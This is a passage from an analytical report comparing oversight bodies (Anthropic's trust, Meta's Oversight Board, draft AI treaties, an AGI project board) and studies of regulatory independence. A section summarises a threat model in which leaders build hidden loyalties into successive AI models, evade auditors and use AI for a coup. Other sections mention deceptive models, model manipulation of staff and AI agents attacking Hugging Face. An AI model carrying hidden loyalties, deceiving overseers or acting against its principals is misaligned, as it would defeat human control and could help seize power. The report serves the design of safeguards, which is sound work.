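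Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the company's filing with the US securities regulator divides votes among five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
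|---|---|---|
| A | The public | One per share |
| F (a single share) | A company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on most matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A narrow set of issues |

Buyers of ordinary shares cannot outvote the founders or the trust (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). This protects the trust from investors who might want faster releases, but not from the founders, who include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei.

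Under the original design, which Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required share would rise as the trust gained seats, but the company did not publish the percentages at the time. A reasonable argument for this provision is that without it, trustees who choose their own successors could run the company badly for decades and nobody could stop them.

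In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from a close reading of the filing that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the company's trust. If he is right, the executives whom the board may need to dismiss can change who picks the board, provided their staff agree. In 2023, OpenAI's employees almost unanimously supported their chief executive and threatened to resign. Anthropic's employees might support their executives too, and they could do so by voting.

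Their support may not be automatic. Employees who joined Anthropic because of its safety promises could side with the trustees, and a public vote would force the founders to explain why they wanted to remove the trust. This is an obstacle, but a weaker one than the requirement that ICANN get outside approval to amend its fundamental bylaws.

The founders lose their share if fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 days in a row. A 450-day transition then begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment. The trust's four directors would then matter much more. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point, but doubts that it is the right body to do so, because he sees it as good at corporate governance but not a specialist in AI safety.

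Until then, a trustee who wants to slow the company down faces heavy financial pressure. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within a year. Delaying an important model could make those bills harder to pay. The listing also lets directors see investors' reaction in the share price within minutes.

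There is no record of the trustees removing a director or of stockholders overriding the trustees. The trust has used its ordinary power to choose directors, but it has never had to defend one against the founders. In principle, the trust's four directors could dismiss Dario Amodei as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but he would keep his part of the founders' 50.1 per cent.

### Meta's Oversight Board

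Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has given the outsiders on its Oversight Board the final say on the much smaller question of whether particular posts should stay up. The board, which heard its first cases in late 2020, consists of lawyers, journalists, academics and former politicians from many countries.

Meta did not want to pay Oversight Board members directly, because critics would have called them employees. It set up an irrevocable trust with $130 million and added $150 million in 2022. The trust owns a company that employs the board's staff and contracts with its members. Meta appointed the trustees. It cannot take back money it has already given, but the money will eventually run out, and Meta decides whether to add more. Company-funded checks commonly have this weakness, since a company's directors can follow the charter fully and still let the oversight body close for lack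 of money.

Members of Meta's Oversight Board have unusually clear protection against removal. They can serve up to three terms of three years each. The trustees may dismiss a member for breaking the board's code of conduct but not for a decision about content, and Meta can't dismiss anyone. Members are better protected from Meta than members of the HFEA are from a minister.

Users can appeal to the Oversight Board after Meta has ruled on a post, and Meta can refer cases itself. The board selects only a few of the very many appeals it receives. If it orders Meta to remove or restore a post, Meta must comply unless that would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta must respond to these recommendations publicly, normally within 60 days, but may reject them.

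A case from Cambodia shows the difference between the Oversight Board's binding rulings and its recommendations. In January 2023 the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence in a speech streamed on Facebook. Meta found that the speech broke its rules but left it up as newsworthy. The board overruled Meta in June and also urged it to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta removed the video, as it had to, but declined to suspend the accounts.

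The board also depends on Meta for facts. In 2021 it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but told Facebook to replace the indefinite penalty with one found in its rules. Months later, leaked documents revealed the scale of "cross-check", a system that gave prominent users extra review before Facebook removed their posts. The board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about it. The board mostly has to ask Meta questions and trust the answers, whereas the PCLOB's staff can read government files.

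On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. Meta's Oversight Board had no vote on the changes and could not restore the old policies, though it could rule on individual posts under the new ones. At first the board welcomed a review of fact-checking. In April it criticised Meta for making the changes hastily and with no public sign that the company had studied their effects on human rights.

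Meta's control over its own rules limits the Oversight Board's binding power more than the charter suggests. The board judges posts partly against those rules, so Meta can change the likely outcome of future cases by rewriting them. The board also considers international human rights standards, which Meta cannot rewrite, and it can still order the company to remove a post that the new rules allow. But the board issues only a few dozen rulings a year, too few to replace a policy that covers billions of posts.

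Companies have treated advisers worse when those advisers had no binding power. In 2019 Google announced an outside council on AI and closed it a week later, after a row over its members. In 2022 Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced a plan for armed drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. A trust and a ban on dismissing members for their decisions would at least have let Google's council survive that row.

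### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI shelved its model, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press and Forbes.

OpenAI already has a safety committee, although the Foundation's board runs it. A committee of company directors would be weaker, because directors normally owe duties to shareholders and depend on managers for information. Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* had earlier discussed making a security and safety committee mandatory at AI start-ups, whereas the accord makes it voluntary.

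The external auditor could add more, since few of these companies have let outsiders check their safety work permanently. An audit's value would depend on who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, and whether anyone outside the company reads the result. Rosenbacke and colleagues want outside checkers whom the company neither pays nor controls. They also point out that at most AI laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. An auditor who finds a serious fault just before a release would need a regulator, a court or a determined board committee to act on it.

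The accord provides none of these. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. An overseer could embarrass a company that broke its word, which may matter when the company wants government contracts or lighter regulation. But the overseer could also overlook a breach by a company the president likes.

Other laws might give the promises some indirect force. A listed company that misleads investors about its safety controls risks a lawsuit, and Anthropic now has public shareholders who could bring one. The FTC's commissioners can bring cases against businesses that deceive consumers, but since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president, who also signed the accord, can fire them at will.

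## Draft charters for AI bodies that do not yet exist

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta designed their own checks while competing. If a check fails at one company, its rivals still have comparable technology and a government can still step in. Some researchers expect that a single organisation will one day control the most advanced AI in a country or the world, or propose that one should. Since 2025 they have drafted rules for a treaty body that would stop anyone from building superintelligent AI, an international venture that would build it, and a board over a project run by the US government. None of these bodies exists, so the only way to test the drafts is to work out who could do what under each clause.

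### How a project leader could stage a coup

A coup normally needs soldiers and officials to carry out the plotters' orders, and in an established democracy most of them would refuse. Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this protection could disappear once AI can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers. The group thinks the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

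A leader could openly demand AI that obeys one person. The report describes a scenario in which an army buys robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first. A chief executive who had replaced the engineers with obedient AI could secretly order it to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of models. Each generation would pass the allegiance on, until one of them was running weapons that the army had tested and accepted. A few people could also keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them to hack military robots, design new weapons or outmanoeuvre political opponents. They would not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

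Hidden loyalties in AI models are a greater danger if one project is far ahead. When several developers are roughly level, they can examine one another's models, and an army can buy from more than one of them. With a single leading project, the people best able to find a hidden loyalty would work for the organisation that might have put it there, and the AI helping them search might have the same loyalty.

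All of this is a forecast that assumes AI far more capable than anything available when the report came out in April 2025. The two routes that rely on loyal AI also assume that governments or armies will put such systems in charge of important work. Researchers have already trained models to deceive users about their aims, but the report describes this deception as basic and easy to discover.

If the forecast is even partly right, though, an ordinary removal clause may not be enough. The clauses at ICANN and OpenAI rely on dismissed officials losing their power when they lose their jobs, but an official whose AI systems stayed secretly loyal would keep that power. Employees would also have less influence. In 2023 OpenAI's staff decided who ran the company by threatening to resign, but a leader who had replaced the staff with AI would not face that threat.

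### The oversight that the coup report recommends

Forethought's first recommendation is to avoid a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. The report accepts that centralising the work could slow a dangerous race, leave more money for safety and make the technology harder to steal. If a government does set up a single project, the report recommends that:

- legislative committees and courts oversee it, ideally along with allied countries;
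- several organisations be able to sell access to the models it trains;
- formal rules forbid anyone to use its AI for the political gain of a person or party;
- no single official be able to take too many decisions alone.

The report also recommends that many employees, along with executive-branch officials, legislators from all the major parties and outside experts, know what the project's AI can do and who is using it. Auditors should be able to inspect the models' internals and the training data, and ideally the code. Security must protect against even the most senior executives, for example by requiring several people to approve any use of a model without safeguards.

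Most oversight bodies in other fields have much less access than this. The PCLOB's members can read secret files, but a file is easier to understand than a model with hundreds of billions of numerical settings. An auditor could have every document and still miss a hidden loyalty in the model, so the right of access is of little use unless the auditor has AI good enough to make use of it.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. It replies that removing some of them requires another party's consent, as with the terms of a contract between a government and an AI company. It also expects many would-be plotters to act only if they have an easy opportunity. The second reply is more persuasive, because a safeguard that a determined leader could remove might still stop an opportunist. The first is weaker in the case that matters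 most, since a single government-run project might have no independent company on the other side of the contract.

### A treaty governed by two rivals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group, regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the institute, sets out a draft treaty that would halt the development of such AI, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations in AI training. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as many. Runs above 10²² would need approval. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in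 a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research that could bring superintelligence closer.

Article III creates two bodies to run this system. The Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China. It appoints the Director-General, oversees the technical staff, approves challenge inspections, decides policy and adopts the budget. "All proactive Executive Council decisions" require consensus, and the status quo remains without it. The Council may invite other countries to join its discussions and show them sensitive information, but the article gives them no vote.

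The Coalition Technical Body does the daily work, such as tracking chips and monitoring research. A Director-General leads it for a four-year term, renewable once, and can create or close its technical divisions. Each Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions. Council members pay for the regular budget in proportions the Council sets.

The entire removal clause reads: "The Executive Council can recall the Director-General." Article III does not define a "proactive" decision, but recall would probably count as one, because it changes who is in office. In that case, either the United States or China could block it. If the Director-General treated American training runs leniently and questioned every Chinese one, the United States could block a recall that China wanted. China could still veto individual decisions and refuse a second term, but it might have to wait up to four years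 for a replacement.

The consensus rule also has an advantage, because neither country could dismiss a Director-General over the other's objection. An American campaign like the one against José Bustani would fail unless China joined it. The rule therefore protects a Director-General who has annoyed one of the two countries, whether for good reasons or bad, but if a Director-General annoyed both, for example by discovering that both were cheating, they could still agree to the dismissal.

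If recall did not count as proactive, the result could be worse, because a single member might claim the right to dismiss the Director-General alone. The Director-General would then need the continued approval of two rivals to stay in office. A drafter could settle this by adding a short clause on whether recall counts as proactive.

Article III also does not provide for an acting Director-General. After a recall or at the end of a term, the post could stay empty until both countries agreed on a successor. Only the Director-General can issue emergency orders, so a country that wanted to avoid tighter limits could reject every candidate.

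### Can the Director-General repeat an emergency order?

When waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the limits on training, the size at which owners must declare chip clusters, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change expires after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

The draft does not prevent the Director-General from reissuing an order on the thirty-first day. A Council member could presumably veto the new order, since each member can veto the Technical Body's decisions. But the thirty-day limit requires both countries to approve an extension, whereas reissued orders would continue unless one country vetoed them. ICANN's fundamental and ordinary bylaws differ in the same way.

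Only the United States and China can protect themselves with a veto. If a temporary order classified some of a smaller country's research as dangerous, and neither of the two large countries objected, the Director-General could renew the order every month for years.

The article also lets the Director-General loosen a limit as well as tighten it, although a security risk would more often be a reason to tighten. A looser limit could do lasting damage within thirty days. By the figures that Scher and colleagues give, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach the 10²⁴ limit in under three hours. In a month it could perform more than 250 times as many operations, and the resulting model would still exist after the order lapsed. American and Chinese inspectors would first have to approve the run in writing, so this could not happen without both countries' cooperation. An invented addition to the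 article would close both gaps:

> An emergency change may only tighten a limit. The Director-General may not repeat the change in the same or similar terms within twelve months unless the Council approves.

### What the other articles leave out

No other article sets grounds for recall or provides for a hearing or an appeal. The draft also lacks a rule like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention that forbids the Director-General to take instructions from any government. Scher and colleagues present their text as an illustration and leave many details to annexes, but they do not list the discipline of officials among those details.

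The draft requires the Technical Body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or produces, unfiltered. Each country would check this against the findings of its own intelligence services. The draft creates no inspector to investigate the Technical Body, but two suspicious rivals might well audit it better than an inspector paid by the Director-General, because each has a strong motive to catch the Director-General favouring the other. They would have little reason, though, to report an abuse that suited both of them.

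The Technical Body may exempt activities that the Director-General considers safe, and an exemption can allow training above the strict limit. The obvious uses are medical technology and self-driving cars. But if the United States and China both wanted a generous exemption for their own laboratories, no other country could vote against it or recall the official who granted it.

Whistleblowers get much better protection. The treaty protects people from dismissal, prosecution and other retaliation if they report a violation of it, or another serious risk of human extinction, in good faith and with credible information. Secrecy agreements do not bind them, and member states must offer them and their families asylum. These rules would cover an employee of the Technical Body who saw the Director-General hide an illegal training run, but probably not one who reported favouritism in hiring or misuse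 of the budget. The Technical Body runs the main reporting channel, which is awkward for someone accusing its head, but member states must also open their own channels.

The public would depend on the Director-General for details of the Technical Body's tests of AI models. The Director-General may publish them if this seems necessary to reduce the chance of extinction. All member states may attend a review conference every three years, but the draft does not let the conference order changes. The Council can amend the treaty by consensus, and it must consider other countries' suggestions but does not have to adopt them. A country that objects may leave after twelve months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

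Either of the two Council members could also block a challenge inspection on its own territory, because these inspections need consensus. Scher and colleagues modelled them on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which no country can block a visit alone. Under the AI treaty, the United States and China would have to rely on spying on each other and on what they could infer from a refusal.

### Votes in proportion to investment

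The philosopher William MacAskill wants an international project that would build AGI rather than prevent it. By AGI he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", which borrows from the organisation countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. He describes the plan as work in progress that is almost certainly wrong in its details.

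The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI, and would pay for much larger training runs than they could otherwise afford. Members would need the project's permission to train models outside it using more than 10²⁷ operations. That threshold is a thousand times the limit in the superintelligence treaty.

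Countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that obey the project's limits, whether or not they join. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other countries and to companies, but companies would have no votes.

Forethought's note ends with a draft treaty in plain English. The draft names no officials and has no rules for appointing or removing them. Its list of "major decisions", which need two-thirds of the vote, includes the choice of AI company, the release of a model and amendments to the treaty, but not the removal of officials. Removal would therefore need only a simple majority, like all other decisions. The United States, which would hold a majority of the votes, could dismiss any official on its own, and the other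 countries could not dismiss anyone without its support.

Adding removal to the list of major decisions would help less than it seems. The table shows who could remove an official under each rule.

| Rule for removal | Could the United States do it alone? | Could the others do it without the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Yes, with 52 of 100 votes | No, they have 48 |
| Two-thirds, if countries hold all the equity | No, it needs about 15 more votes | No |
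| Two-thirds, if companies hold the 23 per cent or nobody has bought it yet | Yes, with 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent | No, they have 25 |
| Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders | No, it needs at least five other founders | No |

The third row assumes that shares without votes do not count towards the total. This assumption matters most at the beginning, before the project has sold the 23 per cent. The United States could then pass any major decision alone, including an amendment to the treaty. Its share of the vote would be larger still if countries that receive some of the 10 per cent without joining cannot vote, which the text leaves unclear.

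The rule in the last row would prevent this by requiring two-thirds of the founders, as well as two-thirds of the votes, for major decisions. MacAskill includes it in the main part of his note, but the draft treaty requires only the votes. The omission may be an oversight, but it removes the one voting rule that reliably stops the United States from acting alone.

None of the four rules lets the other founders remove an official whom the United States wants to keep. An American official who secretly gave Washington control of the AI would therefore be safe from dismissal, and the other founders have most reason to fear this kind of abuse.

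MacAskill adds technical safeguards to the votes. In the main part of the note, leaders of all the founding countries have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, half of which are in the United States. If technically feasible, the project also encrypts its models and divides them among the founders, so that nobody can use them unless two-thirds of the founders agree. These safeguards are intended to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once the project has built AGI. They address the danger in the coup report better than a removal clause would, because they could cut off the AI even if the person in charge refused to leave. However, American troops could surround a data centre in the United States and disconnect its kill switch, and the other founders could not control a copy of the model that someone had already decrypted.

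The draft treaty mentions neither the switches nor the encryption. It also provides for no inspector for the project, no protection for whistleblowers and no public review. MacAskill expects a coalition of democracies to insist on checks and balances because each would fear losing power to the others. That is plausible, but the democracies would have to negotiate nearly all of those checks themselves.

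### A board over an American project

The US government might instead build AGI alone. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make such a project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether the government should pursue it. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance, and drew many of her ideas from nuclear regulation, aviation and manufacturing.

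Her main check is a civilian-led board of technical experts with binding power, which Congress would grant by law. The project's technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the next step is acceptably safe. A supermajority of the board would have to approve it at each of these points:

1. before the main training of a model begins;
2. after the main training, before staff refine the model;
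3. before the project uses the model internally;
4. before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

The third checkpoint comes before internal use, the stage at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Unlike Oakland's, the default also favours caution, because the work would stop if the board were divided or silent.

Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run. The request would go to a single duty officer, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would decide whether to resume. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any production-line worker can stop the line. She recognises that a saboteur could abuse the power, but expects this to do limited harm because a pause would need senior approval after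 about an hour.

Employees who disagreed with a decision could use a dissent channel modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel, preferably from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews each case. In the AI project, the panel could come from an internal audit team, and a representative could argue the case to keep the employee anonymous. The employee could also appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the channel to resolve disagreements, because managers can easily ignore one that only collects reports. She notes that employees have sometimes faced retaliation at agencies that forbid it, and that nobody has tested whether existing whistleblower laws cover dissent channels.

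The board's weak point is its independence from the president. Approving or stopping a government training run looks like executive power, so after *Trump v. Slaughter* a president could probably dismiss the members at will, whatever the statute said. As on the regulatory commissions, a supermajority rule would then help only if it required a fixed number of votes, and only until the president found replacements who would vote yes.

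The safety case might survive better than the board, because Congress could make it a legal condition of every training run, whoever sat on the board. But a court can enforce that condition only if someone sues, and outsiders would know little about a secret project. The dissent channel and the audit team would be especially useful here, because they could create a written record for Congress even if the board approved everything. Employees would use them only if they trusted the promise of protection.

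Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the president to be able to order an immediate halt. This power is less worrying than the power to dismiss, because stopping a training run by mistake usually wastes time and money, while continuing one by mistake could do irreversible harm.

### A named owner and a tested stop

All these drafts give someone the power to stop dangerous work, but that power may fail when someone tries to use it. In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed a test for AI laboratories that also suits these drafts. It requires a named person to be responsible for the decision to stop, and a published date and number to show that the stop has worked. Outsiders can check this without understanding the technology.

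The superintelligence treaty does only moderately well by this standard. The Technical Body can pause a training run that shows worrying behaviour, but the draft does not specify which official decides. The American and Chinese inspectors at a training site are easier to identify, because each can refuse approval before a run starts. The treaty also allows for devices that would let the Council shut down chips remotely, but the Council would presumably have to agree first, and the draft does not require anyone to test the devices.

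In MacAskill's proposal, the leaders of the founding countries hold the kill switches, but he does not explain whether one leader could use them alone. If each could, New Zealand's prime minister could halt a project worth trillions of dollars. If they all had to agree, the American president could prevent a shutdown. A trial would force the founders to settle this early. It would also show them, before they depended on the switches, whether a Dutch order would stop a data centre in Texas.

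Hastings-Woodhouse comes closest, because her duty officer is a named person with a single job. She points out that pausing a training run is technically simple and that the delay would come from getting permission. She suggests regular drills for sending emergency warnings to the president, based on exercises that the State Department already runs. It would be easy to extend them to the stop itself, as in this invented clause:

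> The duty officer halts one training run every three months, on a date the project's managers do not know in advance. The board publishes the date and the number of minutes between the order and the halt.

A drill like this would reveal a missing password, an unclear chain of command or a manager who thinks the order is optional. It would not show that the officer would give the same order when a rival country was close behind and the president wanted results. A short pause in a drill disrupts little, so nobody has much reason to resist it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend counting changed decisions, which would be better evidence of how managers behave when they have a lot to lose.

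A named owner is also easier to pressure, because the president would know whom to call and a plotter would know whom to replace. Sharing the power among several people would make it harder to capture but less clear who failed to act. One solution is to let any of several named people stop the work but require all of them to agree before it resumes.

### The case for short charters

Both draft treaties leave a lot out on purpose. Scher and colleagues want their treaty's limits to keep up with the technology. They cite research suggesting that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after about fifteen months, a model trained at the treaty's strict limit would match an earlier one trained with four times as much computing power. The treaty's research restrictions are supposed to slow this trend, but a discovery could still suddenly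 make the limits too loose. A Director-General who had to wait for a conference of all the member states might act too late.

They also need the United States and China to sign. Most advanced AI development happens there, and neither country would let a majority of smaller states decide its security policy. Scher and colleagues add that a treaty is easier to adapt when few parties have to agree. Forethought's Intelsat plan gives the United States most of the votes for similar reasons. MacAskill thinks the most likely alternative is American control with no foreign votes, in which case even a weak check by eight allies would be an improvement.

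These are good arguments for a small council and a fast emergency power, but much less convincing reasons to omit rules on removal. A limit on training may need to change within hours, but there is time to spend weeks on an inquiry into an official's conduct, especially if the charter lets the council suspend the official in the meantime. An independent finding about a Director-General would not bind the United States or China on any question of security. It would only prevent them from dismissing the Director-General without a reason, or from keeping one whom an inquiry had found corrupt. Governments may still want that freedom, but they do not need it to stop dangerous AI.

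The Council's speed also depends on whether its members agree, not just on how many there are. Two members who can each veto everything could respond within an hour if they agreed, but a dispute could block any action for years. Meanwhile, each year of progress in AI would make the old limits weaker.

Critics may also worry that the treaty would help authoritarian governments, because it centralises computing power and has officials track AI researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse these powers, but reply that without a treaty, one to ten people at a private company might end up controlling a superintelligence, with very little public oversight. The comparison is fair if the choice is between their draft and no treaty. But they also mention multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency as ways to prevent abuse inside each country, and the draft does little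 to require transparency from the Technical Body itself.

Leaving these rules for later would be risky, because the officials and governments they restrain would then have to agree to them. Under the superintelligence treaty, only the Council can adopt an amendment. Intelsat for AGI is explicitly an interim arrangement, and its members must agree on a permanent one within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If the smaller founders waited until AGI existed, they would be asking the United States to accept new limits when it already hosted half of the project's computing power.

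## Which drafting choices made the difference

Anyone turning those drafts into a working charter will have to decide which of the missing rules to add. Existing bodies offer some guidance, so the table compares them on the five questions and shows what happened when someone relied on the check.

| Case | Appointment | Information | Powers | Removal | Durability | When tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
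| ICANN's community | Five groups choose their own people | Accounts and minutes | Reject, approve, remove | Directors at will, after a forum | Core bylaws need three groups' consent | Petitions found no allies |
| OPCW, 2002 | Member states | No independent inquiry | Dismissal, by implication | No grounds or procedure | Members can withhold dues | Head dismissed unlawfully |
| FTC and NRC minority members | President and Senate | Full files | Vote and dissent | For cause, now void or in doubt | Seats can stay empty | Dismissed without cause |
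| PCLOB | President and Senate | Secret files | Report | Statute silent | Fixed quorum of three | Influential in 2014, silenced in 2025 |
| Oakland's commission | Nine politicians | What departments hand over | Advise | None over officials | Empty seats, quorum of five | Overruled, but plan gained safeguards |
| Cambridge's board | City manager | Laboratory plans, rival experts | Advise during a moratorium | No rules | Temporary | Conditions became law |
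| HFEA | Health secretary | Applications, inspections | Refuse licences | Minister, if "unable or unfit" | Powers in statute, money under minister | Postponed applications |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Directors chose each other | What executives told them | Dismiss chief executive | At will, by majority | Staff could leave together | Reversed in five days |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Foundation's board | Chair sees company board's papers | Halt a release | Foundation can remove directors | Attorney general gets notice | Two formal delays |
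| Anthropic's trust | Trustees choose successors | Notice of some major changes | Elect and remove directors | Trustees decide on reappointment | Stockholders may override it | No director removed |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Trustees, whom Meta chose | Meta's answers | Binding on single posts | Not for content decisions | Meta adds money and writes the rules | Overruled Meta on posts |
| Draft AI treaty | United States and China | All data, to both | Veto | Recall by consensus, no grounds | Both must agree to amend | Untested |

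The clearest pattern is in the powers column. Checkers got results when the work had to wait for them, as it did for Harvard's laboratory, British embryo research and the two models that OpenAI's committee delayed. They got safeguards at best when the work went on regardless, as in Oakland. The PCLOB is an exception, because it helped to end a surveillance programme that was already running, though only after a leak had made the programme notorious. OpenAI's old board is the opposite exception, because it had one of the strongest powers in the table but the staff would not accept its decision.

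Most checks seem to need good information, but several failed even with it. The PCLOB could read secret files and still lost its quorum. Meta's board needs less information than the others because its members can judge a single post by looking at it.

The wording of a removal clause mattered less than how soon a court would enforce it. José Bustani and the PCLOB's members lost their jobs under rules that named no grounds for removal, but the FTC's commissioners also lost theirs, even though their statute did name grounds. Lisa Cook of the Federal Reserve kept her seat because the courts acted while she was still in office.

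The appointment column shows no relationship between who chooses a board and how much influence it has. Cambridge's board, chosen entirely by one official, had more influence than Oakland's, where nine politicians share the appointments. A single appointer is more dangerous when that person can also dismiss members or refuse them a second term.

Nearly every permanent check lacks some protection it needs to last, and the easiest gap to exploit is usually an empty seat. Cambridge's board avoided this problem because it only had to last a few months.

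Twelve cases cannot prove much, especially since most became well known through a public fight, and a check that prevents trouble attracts less attention. Larger samples help to correct for this.

### Independence on paper and in practice

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, asked whether regulators with more independence in law also have more in practice. They traced the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in 17 Western European countries and scored each agency's statute on items such as term length, grounds for dismissal and budget control. Political pressure is hard to observe directly, so they looked for rapid turnover of chief executives and departures within six months of a change of government as signs of it.

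The scores for law and practice were almost uncorrelated, at 0.03 where 1 would be a perfect match. Statutes did matter once Hanretty and Koop allowed for other differences between countries, such as the strength of the rule of law and the number of parties or institutions able to block a government's plans. Raising an agency's formal independence by one standard deviation, a typical gap between agencies, raised its actual independence by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The same increase in the rule of law had roughly twice the effect. The result for statutes is fragile, because it lost statistical significance when Hanretty and Koop counted departures within nine or twelve months instead of six.

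Greece's financial regulator illustrates the size of the effect. To become as independent as its German counterpart, it would need one of the most protective statutes in the sample, and Greece would also have to become as law-abiding as Norway.

Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, compared 16 European regulators in more detail. Their measure of actual independence included partisan appointments, politicians' influence on the budget and how often people moved between politics and the agency. The statutes explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in actual independence, and the link could have been due to chance. Germany's financial regulator was more independent than its statute suggested, and the Dutch telecoms regulator was less so. They conclude that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence, as Maggetti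 (2007) had argued in *De facto independence after delegation*.

Formal independence does not guarantee better results for the public either. LSE's *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (2015) reports that the formal independence of national competition authorities had no significant effect on foreign investment or inflation. Its author suggests that actual independence might have had an effect.

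Hanretty and Koop's examples are more useful to a drafter than their averages. They found few outright dismissals, since most chief executives who fell out with a government resigned first. Far more often, the government waited for the term to end and chose someone else. Portugal's government declined to reappoint Abel Mateus, the head of its competition authority, after he argued with ministers over his tough action against former state utilities. A clause allowing dismissal only for cause would not have protected him. A single long term would not have kept him in office either, but it would have removed reappointment as a reward for pleasing ministers.

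### What helps international organisations perform

The best evidence on international bodies is Lall's *Making International Institutions Work* (2023), which covers 54 institutions, most of them in development, health, humanitarian aid or the environment. Lall measured their performance by donor governments' ratings and their freedom from member states by a survey of officials. Institutions with more freedom in practice got better ratings. The freedom their official rules gave them predicted neither their ratings nor their freedom in practice.

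Lall concludes that the main threat to these institutions is governments pursuing narrow interests, not uncontrolled officials, an argument he also makes in *Beyond Institutional Design*. In his account, two things protect an institution better than its charter does: a wide network of partner organisations that would lose out if a government took control, and work that governments find hard to monitor, such as field operations.

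Misconduct is also easier to hide in work that governments cannot easily monitor. Lall therefore examined whether accountability hinders performance. He scored each institution on public access to information, evaluation, complaints from outsiders, investigation of staff misconduct and outside participation. Institutions with stronger access rules and complaint procedures had better performance ratings. The other three mechanisms showed no clear benefit on their own in his basic analysis, and independence from governments made a bigger difference than any of the five.

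Donors may like open institutions and rate them generously, although Lall reports similar results across different performance indicators. His sample includes neither the OPCW nor the IAEA. States have stronger reasons to interfere with weapons inspectors than with a vaccine programme, so the findings may not fully apply to a body that polices AI.

### Does civilian oversight change policing?

Studies of police oversight have produced conflicting results. A review by the Council on Criminal Justice describes an early American study in which departments with external civilian oversight upheld fewer public complaints. In a later study of eight cities, independent civilian review raised the odds that investigators would uphold a complaint by 78 per cent. A 2019 study of 80 places with oversight boards linked the boards to smaller racial disparities.

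Other research has found no such benefit. *Does civilian oversight impact police legitimacy?* (Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) cites research on major US cities that found no significant change in killings by officers, racial disparities or the share of crimes solved after a city set up a review board. *Public Participation in Policing* (Ochs) found that one model of citizen review, the "process audit", was associated with more lethal force in the largest cities.

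The number of complaints upheld is a poor measure of success, because it may rise when investigators become fairer or when officers behave worse. Killings and use of force are better measures, but the evidence that review boards reduce them is weak. However, the studies group boards that have a lawyer and full access to files with boards that can only read what the police send them, so the average may hide a benefit from the stronger boards.

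Counting how often governments adopt the recommendations of citizens' assemblies would be misleading for similar reasons. A government could adopt an assembly's fifty modest proposals but not its one important proposal.

### Places with strong checks are different to begin with

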